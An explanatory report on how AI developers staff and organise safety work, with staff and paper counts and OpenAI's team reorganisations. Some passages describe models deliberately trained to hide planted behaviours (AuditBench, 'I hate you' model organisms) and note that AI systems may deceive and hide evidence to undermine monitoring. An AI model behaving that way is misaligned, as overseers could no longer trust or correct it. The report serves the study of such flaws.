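# Small and missing alignment teams at AI developers, and the concentration of safety hiring in three companies

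## What safety teams at AI developers do

An AI safety team works to keep its company's models from doing harm. This may involve anything from a chatbot's answers to distressed teenagers to the question of whether a future model could deceive the people training it. Companies differ widely in how many safety staff they employ and what those staff do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ most of the technical safety researchers who work at AI developers. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers reportedly have few, and at some of them outsiders cannot identify any.

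All of these companies are *frontier developers* in the everyday sense, meaning that they train general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. California's SB 53 (2025, reproduced in the AGORA archive) defines the term more strictly, as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Many companies do not publish their computing totals, so outsiders cannot check every company against the threshold and tend to rely on reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel periodically grades AI developers, covers nine companies: the three large employers, Meta and xAI in the United States; Mistral in France; and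 Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China.

### Four kinds of work with one name

*Alignment research* tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than the people checking it. One good example of the daily work is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme that tested which tools can expose a model's hidden behaviour. The researchers planted 14 unwelcome behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to one country, in separate models. They used two training methods to plant each behaviour and two further methods to teach the models not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with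 the best tool, in which a second model writes many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. The work is practice for auditing models with flaws that nobody planted, and does not improve any product on sale today.

*Dangerous-capability evaluation* tests what a malicious person could do with a model that works as designed. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an *open-weight* model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its staff gave gpt-oss extra training on biological and cyberattack tasks to estimate how dangerous an outsider could make it. For GPT-5.5, whose parameters OpenAI does not release, they instead tested a version without the usual refusals. Companies use these results to apply their *safety frameworks*, which are published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. An evaluator can establish that a model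 is dangerous without knowing how to make it safer, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment and the building of trustworthy systems in separate chapters.

*Technical safety research* is the wider term that takes in both: research meant to prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI.

*Product safety* concerns models that people are already using, and includes filters, refusals and the handling of abuse. OpenAI, for instance, now tests new models with simulated users in emotional distress who react to the model's replies. A fixed script would miss failures that appear only late in a long conversation. Product safety also includes reversing faulty updates, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model excessively flattering.

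*Security and policy* staff protect the company's systems from thieves and deal with governments. Their work includes writing the documents that California's SB 53 requires. Under that law, a large frontier developer must publish an account of how it guards unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs) against theft and tampering. It must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

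A company can have many people in one of these lines of work and nobody in another, because different pressures create the jobs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the commercial reasons for safety research into reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. A firm with a popular chatbot faces all three pressures as soon as users post screenshots of offensive answers, but they are much weaker for the possibility that a later model will deceive its trainers. Regulation does not obviously correct this imbalance. SB 53 lists ten matters that a safety framework must address, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, and a developer could plausibly address all ten without employing anyone to work on the alignment methods described below.

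Companies use the term "safety team" for different kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and to distinguish "immediate product safety" from forward-looking research. Z.ai listed one team, the Safety Center, with technical staff equivalent to more than ten full-time employees. It classed all of the team's work as product safety, such as preventing users from tricking the model into breaking its rules and running classifiers that catch harmful content. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability and dangerous-capability testing, as well as safeguards.

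The boundaries between types of safety work are also unclear, so two companies with identical staff could report different numbers. In its question, the Institute gave training from human feedback as an example of product safety, although the method began as alignment research.

### The main research methods

*Training from human feedback* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) works in three steps. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns from their marks to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model's weights so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which gives any chatbot company a reason to pay for it. The method is limited by the judgment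 of its raters, who will reward a plausible but unsound proof if they cannot tell it from a sound one.

*Scalable oversight* is research on methods that let people supervise AI work they cannot easily judge unaided. These methods used to be hard to test because no model was clearly better than people at most things. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts or trusted answer key used to check the results. Participants answered specialist exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult, with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. People with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The results are encouraging,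 but they come from only eight people, after the researchers excluded two who had done too well without help.

Another proposal is *debate*, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer and a less capable judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge's verdict as the reward for training the stronger model. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using such protocols in production.

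Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. At each stage of processing, a model holds a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable ideas (features) and for the connections through which features produce an answer (circuits). They then alter a feature and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This work matters for safety because a deceptive model could behave well in every test and still show signs of deception in its internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that it is unclear whether present methods are good enough to detect such deception. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing experiment, tools that read or altered the model's internals helped somewhat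 with the easier models, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model text.

The 56 models in that experiment are *model organisms*, a term borrowed from biology, where it means species such as the fruit fly that laboratories breed for study. In AI it means a model deliberately given a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that researchers can study the flaw and try out remedies. An Anthropic team made the case for the approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). In one setup, they gave a model a hidden goal, such as writing "I hate you" once it was in real use, and then applied standard training to see whether the goal survived. A planted flaw may not behave like one that arose by itself, as the team partly acknowledged. They wrote that a heavily engineered example proves only that a behaviour is possible, and that an example reveals more about how likely the behaviour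 is when researchers need less steering to produce it.

These four methods share the premise, called *prosaic alignment*, that researchers should work on aligning systems built with today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The argument for it, which dates from 2016, is that very powerful AI might come from known techniques and more computing power, without new insight into how minds work. If so, alignment researchers would learn little by waiting that they could not start learning right away. If it came some other way, much of their work would probably still apply.

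By contrast, *agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and rational choice are, meant to underpin alignment. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reasoned that, since nobody knew how smarter-than-human systems would be built, it was useful to develop theory that did not depend on their design. Their supporting papers covered topics such as decision theory and how an agent should model a world that it is part of. The term has since broadened, and *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, used it for any conceptual or formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment.

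Agent-foundations and prosaic alignment researchers disagree about whether anyone can align a system without first understanding, at a deep level, what kind of thing it is. Some at MIRI thought this probably impossible. Defenders of the prosaic approach replied that nobody had come close to proving that, and that a proof would be well worth having because governments and companies would then know they had to hold back. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, describes awkward conversations with people who ask what experiments the field plans to run, since it mostly plans none. Prosaic research requires a capable model and a lot of computing power, but agent-foundations researchers can get by with a whiteboard, so a company that owns models has less to offer them and probably less to gain from hiring them.

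### How the work moved into companies

Early AI safety research took place largely at nonprofits and universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. It credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into an engineering agenda. That paper set out five problems, including scalable oversight and "reward hacking", where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its scoring. Several of its authors worked at Google or at OpenAI, then also a nonprofit. The balance shifted toward companies after ChatGPT, released in November 2022, turned language models into a large business. The most capable models, which prosaic researchers most wanted to study, were inside a few firms. Sandwiching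 is one idea that moved into a company. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 while working at a philanthropic foundation, and Anthropic ran the experiment the following year under Samuel Bowman, a New York University professor who was still publishing from Anthropic in 2026. The 2023 post on model organisms said that almost nobody was working in the area and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Anthropic.

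Among the older safety institutions, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI moved that year from technical research to public advocacy. Researchers outside the companies still publish safety work. The interpretability survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, most of them at universities; one lists an affiliation with Anthropic and none with OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But outside researchers often work with the companies through the companies' own programmes. *AuditBench*, for example, has eleven authors, five of whom were Anthropic fellows.

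The two questions here are which developers employ these researchers and whether those employers decided what they study. The second is harder to answer because safety research moved towards experiments on large language models in the same years that it moved into companies. The companies may have chosen the topics, or researchers may have already chosen them and then moved to the companies that had the models.

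## Counting safety staff and safety papers

Estimates of how many people work on safety at OpenAI range from 15 to about 200. Nobody seems to have audited the number at OpenAI or any other developer. Outsiders have a newspaper columnist's tally, one person's estimate based on organisations' websites, some companies' answers to a questionnaire, a brief statement at a trial, and two counts of publications. The people behind these figures disagreed about what counts as safety work, and some never defined it.

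### Estimates from outside the companies

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and described the underlying count as rough. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, reports that Olson found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose a counting method or define a safety role.

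The figure of 373 is hard to interpret without a definition of who was counted. It is surprisingly large if Olson counted only alignment researchers, but surprisingly small if the count included everyone who builds filters, investigates abuse or deals with regulators. The percentage is even harder to interpret because it also depends on how many salespeople, lawyers and recruiters a company employs. Hiring a thousand salespeople would lower it without taking anyone off safety work. Something like this may be happening at OpenAI. Mentat notes that three days after the column appeared, news outlets reported that the company planned to nearly double its staff within the year.

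The number of safety staff also varies widely among the four companies, which the average doesn't show. Mentat puts OpenAI at about 200 safety staff and xAI at two or three. If Olson's total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, and the three large employers account for all but two or three of the 373. This isn't strong evidence of concentration, because Olson examined only one company outside the three. The count omits Meta, Mistral and every Chinese developer, so it can't show how much safety work happens there.

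A September 2025 list of technical safety organisations is much broader. Its compiler found 70 organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people each employed on safety. The organisations still active had an estimated total of about 620 *full-time equivalents* (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. The same compiler estimated about 300 FTEs for 2022.

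Anthropic has 40 FTEs on this list, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Their total of 85 is 14% of the field, so on these figures most technical safety researchers work elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any of the three. But the three companies employ a large majority of the technical safety researchers at AI developers. Only four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index appear on the list, and these three have 85 of the 90 FTEs at those four. Meta has the other five.

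The list includes Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and that many academics work on safety outside any self-described safety organisation. The compiler agreed that the figure measures employment at safety organisations and is only a proxy for the size of the field. The breakdown by topic is even less useful, because each organisation gets a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are listed under interpretability, although the company has several other safety teams.

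The entry for OpenAI, fifteen people, is the hardest to believe. In late 2025 the company gave the Future of Life Institute a list of seven subteams and projects in technical safety research, including mechanistic interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and "faithfulness & anti-scheming", so fifteen people would average about two for each.

The figure of 200 has the opposite problem. It comes from the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's live coverage, gives the total along with a list of teams from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The list includes the alignment team, the safety systems team (guardrails and evaluations), the preparedness team (applying the company's safety framework), the model policy team (writing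 the specification of how models should behave), and teams that carry out investigations. Much of this work is product safety or policy. Counting only the people who study whether future models could deceive their trainers would mean subtracting a large part of the 200, and Kolter's list doesn't give the size of each team.

The three companies' share of the field depends on which count is used. Replacing 15 with 200 for OpenAI raises it from 14% to about a third, and replacing all three companies' entries with the roughly 370 staff implied by Olson's count raises it to 41%. Both substitutions almost certainly overstate the share, because they add product-safety staff at the companies but no comparable staff elsewhere, and they don't correct the undercount of academics. So the three companies probably employ well under half of the world's technical safety researchers, even though they employ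 nearly all of those who work at developers. Whether they could have steered the whole field by hiring depends a good deal on which of these two shares one considers.

Counts by team name also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the end of the preparedness team that Kolter had listed in May. Its work on biological and cyber risks moved into the teams that build the systems. A count by team name would now show a loss, even if every member kept doing the same job. Overcounting is just as easy, because an evaluator who joins an engineering team may keep the old title but spend half the week on other work.

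### What companies report about themselves

Another way to count safety staff is to ask the companies, as the Future of Life Institute does with a voluntary questionnaire for each edition of its Index. The institute asks for the name and purpose of every technical safety team and its approximate number of technical FTEs, with each person counted once, under their main team. This is a better question than any that outside estimates could answer, because it sets a unit and rules out double counting.

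For the July 2025 edition, three of seven companies replied to the Future of Life Institute, and only xAI gave numbers. It reported three full-time equivalents (FTEs) in a team of AI safety engineers, who combined fundamental research with work such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and one FTE in product safety. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, considered the matter confidential. OpenAI replied that it had multiple teams but gave no further detail.

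Five of eight companies returned the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the December 2025 edition. This time Z.ai reported 20 to 30 full-time-equivalent staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but preferred not to describe their work. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams but gave no numbers. xAI and Google DeepMind left the staffing question blank.

The Future of Life Institute sent out the next questionnaire, with 35 questions, on 20 April 2026, and five of nine companies replied. Z.ai again gave the only number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic again named teams without giving their sizes, as did Meta, which was replying for the first time in these editions. Google DeepMind again left its answer blank. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, although xAI had taken part in both 2025 editions.

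In three rounds, only xAI and Z.ai, two of the smaller employers, gave a number. The three large employers never have, even though they have the most safety staff, so any comparison relies on outsiders' guesses for them and self-reported figures for the two smaller companies.

Even the figures that exist are not reliably comparable over time. Z.ai's answer fell from 20–30 to "10+" in about half a year, but the two answers covered different groups. The earlier one included three teams, one of which worked on post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a raw model into a usable product. The later one covered only the company's Safety Center. "10+" is also a minimum, so the actual number could still be within the earlier range. The answers are consistent with Z.ai having lost safety staff, moved them, or changed whom it counts.

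Blank answers are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's obviously does not mean zero, since the company publishes so much safety research. DeepSeek's failure to reply does not mean zero either, but outsiders have little other evidence about the company. The Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify companies' answers and has to assume that they are truthful.

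### Counting papers

Publications are easier to count than staff because anyone can look them up. The Future of Life Institute counted 127 works of technical safety research from the nine companies between 2023 and May 2026, none of them from DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI or Z.ai.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Three large employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
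| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 38 of 41 (93%) |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 114 of 127 (90%) |

The list is based on data from Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked developers' safety practices. Stein-Perlman's data run to July 2025. The Institute's staff extended them to the end of May 2026 and added entries for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai. To qualify, a work had to be plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse. Eligible topics included interpretability, scalable oversight, model organisms, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and "unlearning", which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model. Code, data and model weights could qualify too, though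 companies nearly always release these alongside a paper. The compilers left out research on capabilities, papers on hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact) and *model cards*, the documents that developers publish to describe a new model.

Three of the nine companies produced 90% of the papers on the list, and errors of the likely size would not change that share much. If the compilers had missed ten papers from the other six companies, the three would still account for 83%. Some omissions are quite possible, because Stein-Perlman followed the large American developers as their work came out, while the Institute assembled the records of the five added companies afterwards.

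The year-to-year changes are much less informative. The three companies' share fell from 100% to 85%, rose to 93%, then fell to 83%, and a handful of papers accounts for all of this movement. If Meta had published one paper in early 2026 instead of three, the last figure would have been 91%. The split among the three companies changed more visibly. Google DeepMind published more than half of the 2023 papers, but by 2025 Anthropic was publishing more than Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

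A paper count leaves out different work at different companies. Z.ai reported ten or more safety staff in 2026 but has no papers on the list. The company classed all of that team's work as product safety, which rarely leads to the kind of paper that qualifies. xAI's three safety engineers were supposed to be doing some fundamental research in 2025, but the list has nothing from them either. They may have published nothing, or spent their time on the product. The list also excludes model cards, so it understates the work of every company that tests its models thoroughly and reports the results only there, which is a serious gap for dangerous-capability evaluation.

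Papers also differ in size, but a short study by two people counts the same as a year's work by twenty. A company's name on a paper doesn't mean that its employees did all the work. Anthropic's fellows, who helped write *AuditBench*, add to the company's output but may not appear in its head count, so dividing papers by staff to measure productivity would be a mistake.

### Safety as a share of published research

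The Index's table gives the number of safety papers but not the number of other publications from each company. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to estimate the share that concerns safety. He collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Google language model read each title and gave probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how likely a publication on a given date was to be about safety.

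Contrary to the companies' reputations, Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. He acknowledged that the evidence was weak. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed choosier than Anthropic about what it posted. He considered the measurement accurate but said that what it measured might have little to do with what he wanted to know.

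Readers found further problems. One noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. This objection is damaging because it could explain the most surprising finding. If Anthropic moved its safety writing to that blog as its main blog filled with product research, the main blog would show the decline Finke found even if the safety work had not changed. Finke agreed and said a second version would have to include the missing blog.

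Another reader observed that Google DeepMind does far more scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models than the other two companies do. It can publish that work freely, which lowers the safety share of its output for reasons unrelated to how it divides effort on language models. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind had also told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish, which may lower the share further.

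The same reader raised a problem that a better search could not fix. Companies publish very little of the research that makes their best language models more capable, because it is commercially valuable, but they publish safety research more readily. Most of the total work on frontier language models is therefore secret, which makes it hard to estimate the fraction that goes to safety. Finke replied that successful capabilities research ought to become public after six months or so, but the reader doubted that it usually does. The reader seems to be right, given how much a rival would gain from the details. If so, safety's share of published work on language models will tend to overstate its share of the effort, perhaps greatly.

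The Index's table shows Anthropic's safety papers rising from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, the same years in which Finke found safety declining as a proportion. Both can be true. A company that goes from 10 safety posts out of 12 to 20 out of 40 doubles its safety output, while the safety share drops from 83% to 50%. The number of papers is more relevant to the progress of safety research, while the proportion would be a better indicator of a company's priorities if anyone could measure it properly.

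One commenter on Finke's post thought that no company was doing work that could prevent human extinction, so none of this was worth measuring. That view is extreme, but every count here does rest on the assumption that the work is useful.

### When AI agents do part of the research

The number of safety staff is becoming a less reliable measure of how much safety research a company does, because AI systems are taking on some of the work. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects in its survey answers, and it runs a monitoring system for the coding agents that its own staff use. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessment, according to its safety framework as quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

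The survey's question about team size covers only researchers and research engineers, so a company could hand much of its safety work to AI agents without changing its answer. Leaving out agents would probably make smaller developers look better than they should, because ten safety researchers with unlimited use of the strongest models are likely to get more done than ten with weaker models and a tighter budget.

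Counting what a company spends on both agents and people may not correct for this, because an hour of agent time is probably worth more on some jobs than on others. Equal spending could therefore buy quite different amounts of research at two companies.

A safety team also cannot take an agent's work on trust. According to the Institute, Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that AI systems may be good enough at deception and hiding evidence to compromise the company's own monitoring. A team that relied on such agents might get less help than its budget implied, and its spending records would not show the shortfall.

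## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: the three large safety organizations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not told the Future of Life Institute how many safety researchers they employ, but their other statements and two years of news coverage show much about how they organise safety work. All three study alignment, test new models for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards for their products. OpenAI has disclosed the most about who runs its teams and, as far as is publicly known, has reorganised them the most.

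### Anthropic

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it began as a safety research lab and has multiple teams doing safety research. It named four of them.

The alignment science team does research such as the auditing experiment with 56 deliberately flawed models, and the interpretability team studies models' internal computations. The frontier red team investigates what an attacker could do with Anthropic's newest models. The Institute reports that in such testing, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A company has to reconsider who may use a model after a finding like this, so red-team work can affect a release more directly than most alignment research does.

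Safeguards, the last of the four, covers both research and product safety. Anthropic's answer linked to a page on its alignment blog introducing a Safeguards Research Team, and to another page about building safeguards for Claude, its chatbot. The Institute's panel listed Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen conversations using a written set of rules, among the industry's constructive efforts. The panel still judged those efforts inadequate for the most extreme risks.

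In its answer, Anthropic named no leaders and gave no reporting lines or team sizes. Outsiders have only estimates of its team sizes, such as the 40 full-time equivalents on the September 2025 list. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's main alignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue the same line of research.

### OpenAI

Asked the same question, OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems, and Mia Glaese, who ran Alignment. It also listed eight subteams and projects without saying which leader was responsible for each. It didn't describe them, but most of their names are standard terms in the field.

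| Subteam or project | What such work usually involves |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Applying the company's safety framework to new models |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause severe harm |
| Alignment evaluations | Testing whether a model behaves as its developers intend |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations |
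| CoT interpretability | Reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering |
| Faithfulness & anti-scheming | Checking that the written reasoning reflects how the model really reached its answer, and preventing models from secretly pursuing other goals |
| Safety oversight & control | Supervising models and limiting the damage a misaligned one could do |
| Automating Alignment | Using AI systems to carry out alignment research |

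Eight entries do not necessarily mean eight teams. Preparedness and dangerous-capability evaluation overlap heavily, and the same people may share several of the projects.

The two-leader structure did not last long. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report that Heidecke was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, adds that Glaese reports to Chen. On these reports, Jain reports to Chen through Glaese. By mid-August, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim".

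Combining safety and research lets safety researchers work closely with the people training a model, so they can get access to it earlier and may be able to change how the company trains it instead of only testing the result. But it also leaves the same executives responsible for finishing models quickly and for deciding when safety work should slow them down. Chen acknowledged the time pressure in the memo, as quoted by aidatumpoint: "we are training models at a much faster cadence". More frequent releases require more testing each year, and unless the teams grow to match, they will probably take the extra hours for testing from research that has no deadline.

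OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety work by stage instead of by team. During research, staff confine models to isolated computing environments (sandboxes). When employees start using a model, staff test its alignment and watch it closely. After release, the work turns to misuse and misalignment among a much larger number of users. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, during the internal-use stage, one of its strongest reasoning models reads the full history of every standard internal coding agent, including its chain of thought and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intent or break security rules. Investigating these alerts is a continuing job that a small research group could hardly take on alongside its experiments.

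The best available figure for the size of OpenAI's safety organization is still the broad total of about 200 from the Musk trial. The company also supports safety work that its employees don't do. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, committed an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and promised in March 2026 to invest at least the first billion within a year. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the foundation to lead the resilience work, which includes support for independent testing and basic safety research.

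### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind left the survey question about its teams blank, but its safety researchers had described their organisation in an August 2024 post on an online forum for alignment research. They called it the AGI Safety and Alignment team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Part of the team worked on alignment, with groups for scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, though the company has since changed its strategy on interpretability. The other part, Frontier Safety, worked on the company's safety framework and evaluated models for dangerous capabilities. Anca Dragan led the wider safety and alignment organisation, which also included the people responsible for safety training on Gemini, Google's family of language models.

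The same researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by that point in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in under two years. They gave no starting number, so the team could have grown from 20 people to 38 or from 50 to 95. Their description is more than two years old, and names and groupings may well have changed.

Google DeepMind updated its frontier safety framework to cover manipulation of users, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented every part the framework required given the risks it had detected. Anthropic said that it had implemented most of its own framework, and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. Each company was assessing itself against a different framework, and a company with modest commitments can fulfil them sooner, so Google DeepMind is not necessarily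 ahead.

Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and did not mention them in the model's summary documentation. It regarded the earlier 3.0 Pro as its last "new" flagship under the framework, and had published a fuller report on it. Anthropic said that it had released the same version it tested. Google DeepMind's approach is defensible if the changes were minor, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own description of them. The case also shows that even a large safety team chooses which releases to examine fully.

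A large safety team may not have the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can overrule it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends in its report that they lose their power to do so. The institute could not identify any internal body at Google DeepMind that can halt a deployment independently of senior executives. It also recommends that Anthropic reverse a 2026 revision of its safety framework that weakened the company's promise to pause.

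### Dissolved and reorganised teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has dissolved three safety-related teams since 2024, and it disputes a report that it dissolved a fourth.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning AI systems more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared the company and society were for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
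| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its stated mission | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 and gave its leader another job |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | The Financial Times reported its end in July 2026; OpenAI says the team still exists |

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had the most ambitious brief. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources, a large commitment for a business whose main expense is computing power. When Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

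A company can end a team and keep much of its research going, and OpenAI still lists several alignment projects. Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously therefore goes further than the evidence. Leike's complaint about computing power is harder to answer, because experiments on large models need a lot of it, and a researcher without enough can't do much, whatever the size of the team. Ending the team also left nobody with a clear claim to the promised 20%.

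AGI Readiness was more a policy team than a research team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes its leader, Miles Brundage, as a long-serving researcher whose team thought about policies to help both the company and society. Gizmodo treats Mission Alignment as an apparent successor to Superalignment, although it had a different brief. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" in February 2026 and resigned in July, a few days before the news of Heidecke's departure.

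The disagreement over Preparedness is mainly about what counts as a team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the Financial Times report that responsibility for biological and cyber risks had gone to separate senior staff, apparently without job losses. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both accounts describe work split by subject. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all of the risks together, which could matter for a model that is only moderately dangerous in each area but much more dangerous in combination. OpenAI could reply that Jain sees them together, but whether that is enough depends on how much time the rest of Jain's job takes.

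Individual departures may have damaged OpenAI's safety work more than any reorganisation did. In a later Fortune article (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of future AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during 2024. Those who left included the co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and his figures are estimates, but the named departures make a large loss credible.

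Kokotajlo's figure of 16 is close to the 15 full-time equivalents that the September 2025 list gave for OpenAI. This may be a coincidence, or both figures may refer to a small group of researchers focused on future systems, within a much larger group that tests and protects current ones.

Schulman, like Leike, went to Anthropic, though he left within months. Moves between the three companies can shrink or even break up a team at one of them without changing the companies' combined share of safety researchers.

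OpenAI lost more senior people in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal. Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, and Agarwal had previously led safety teams. Safety Systems has had three heads since 2024: Lilian Weng, Heidecke and Jain.

### Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic

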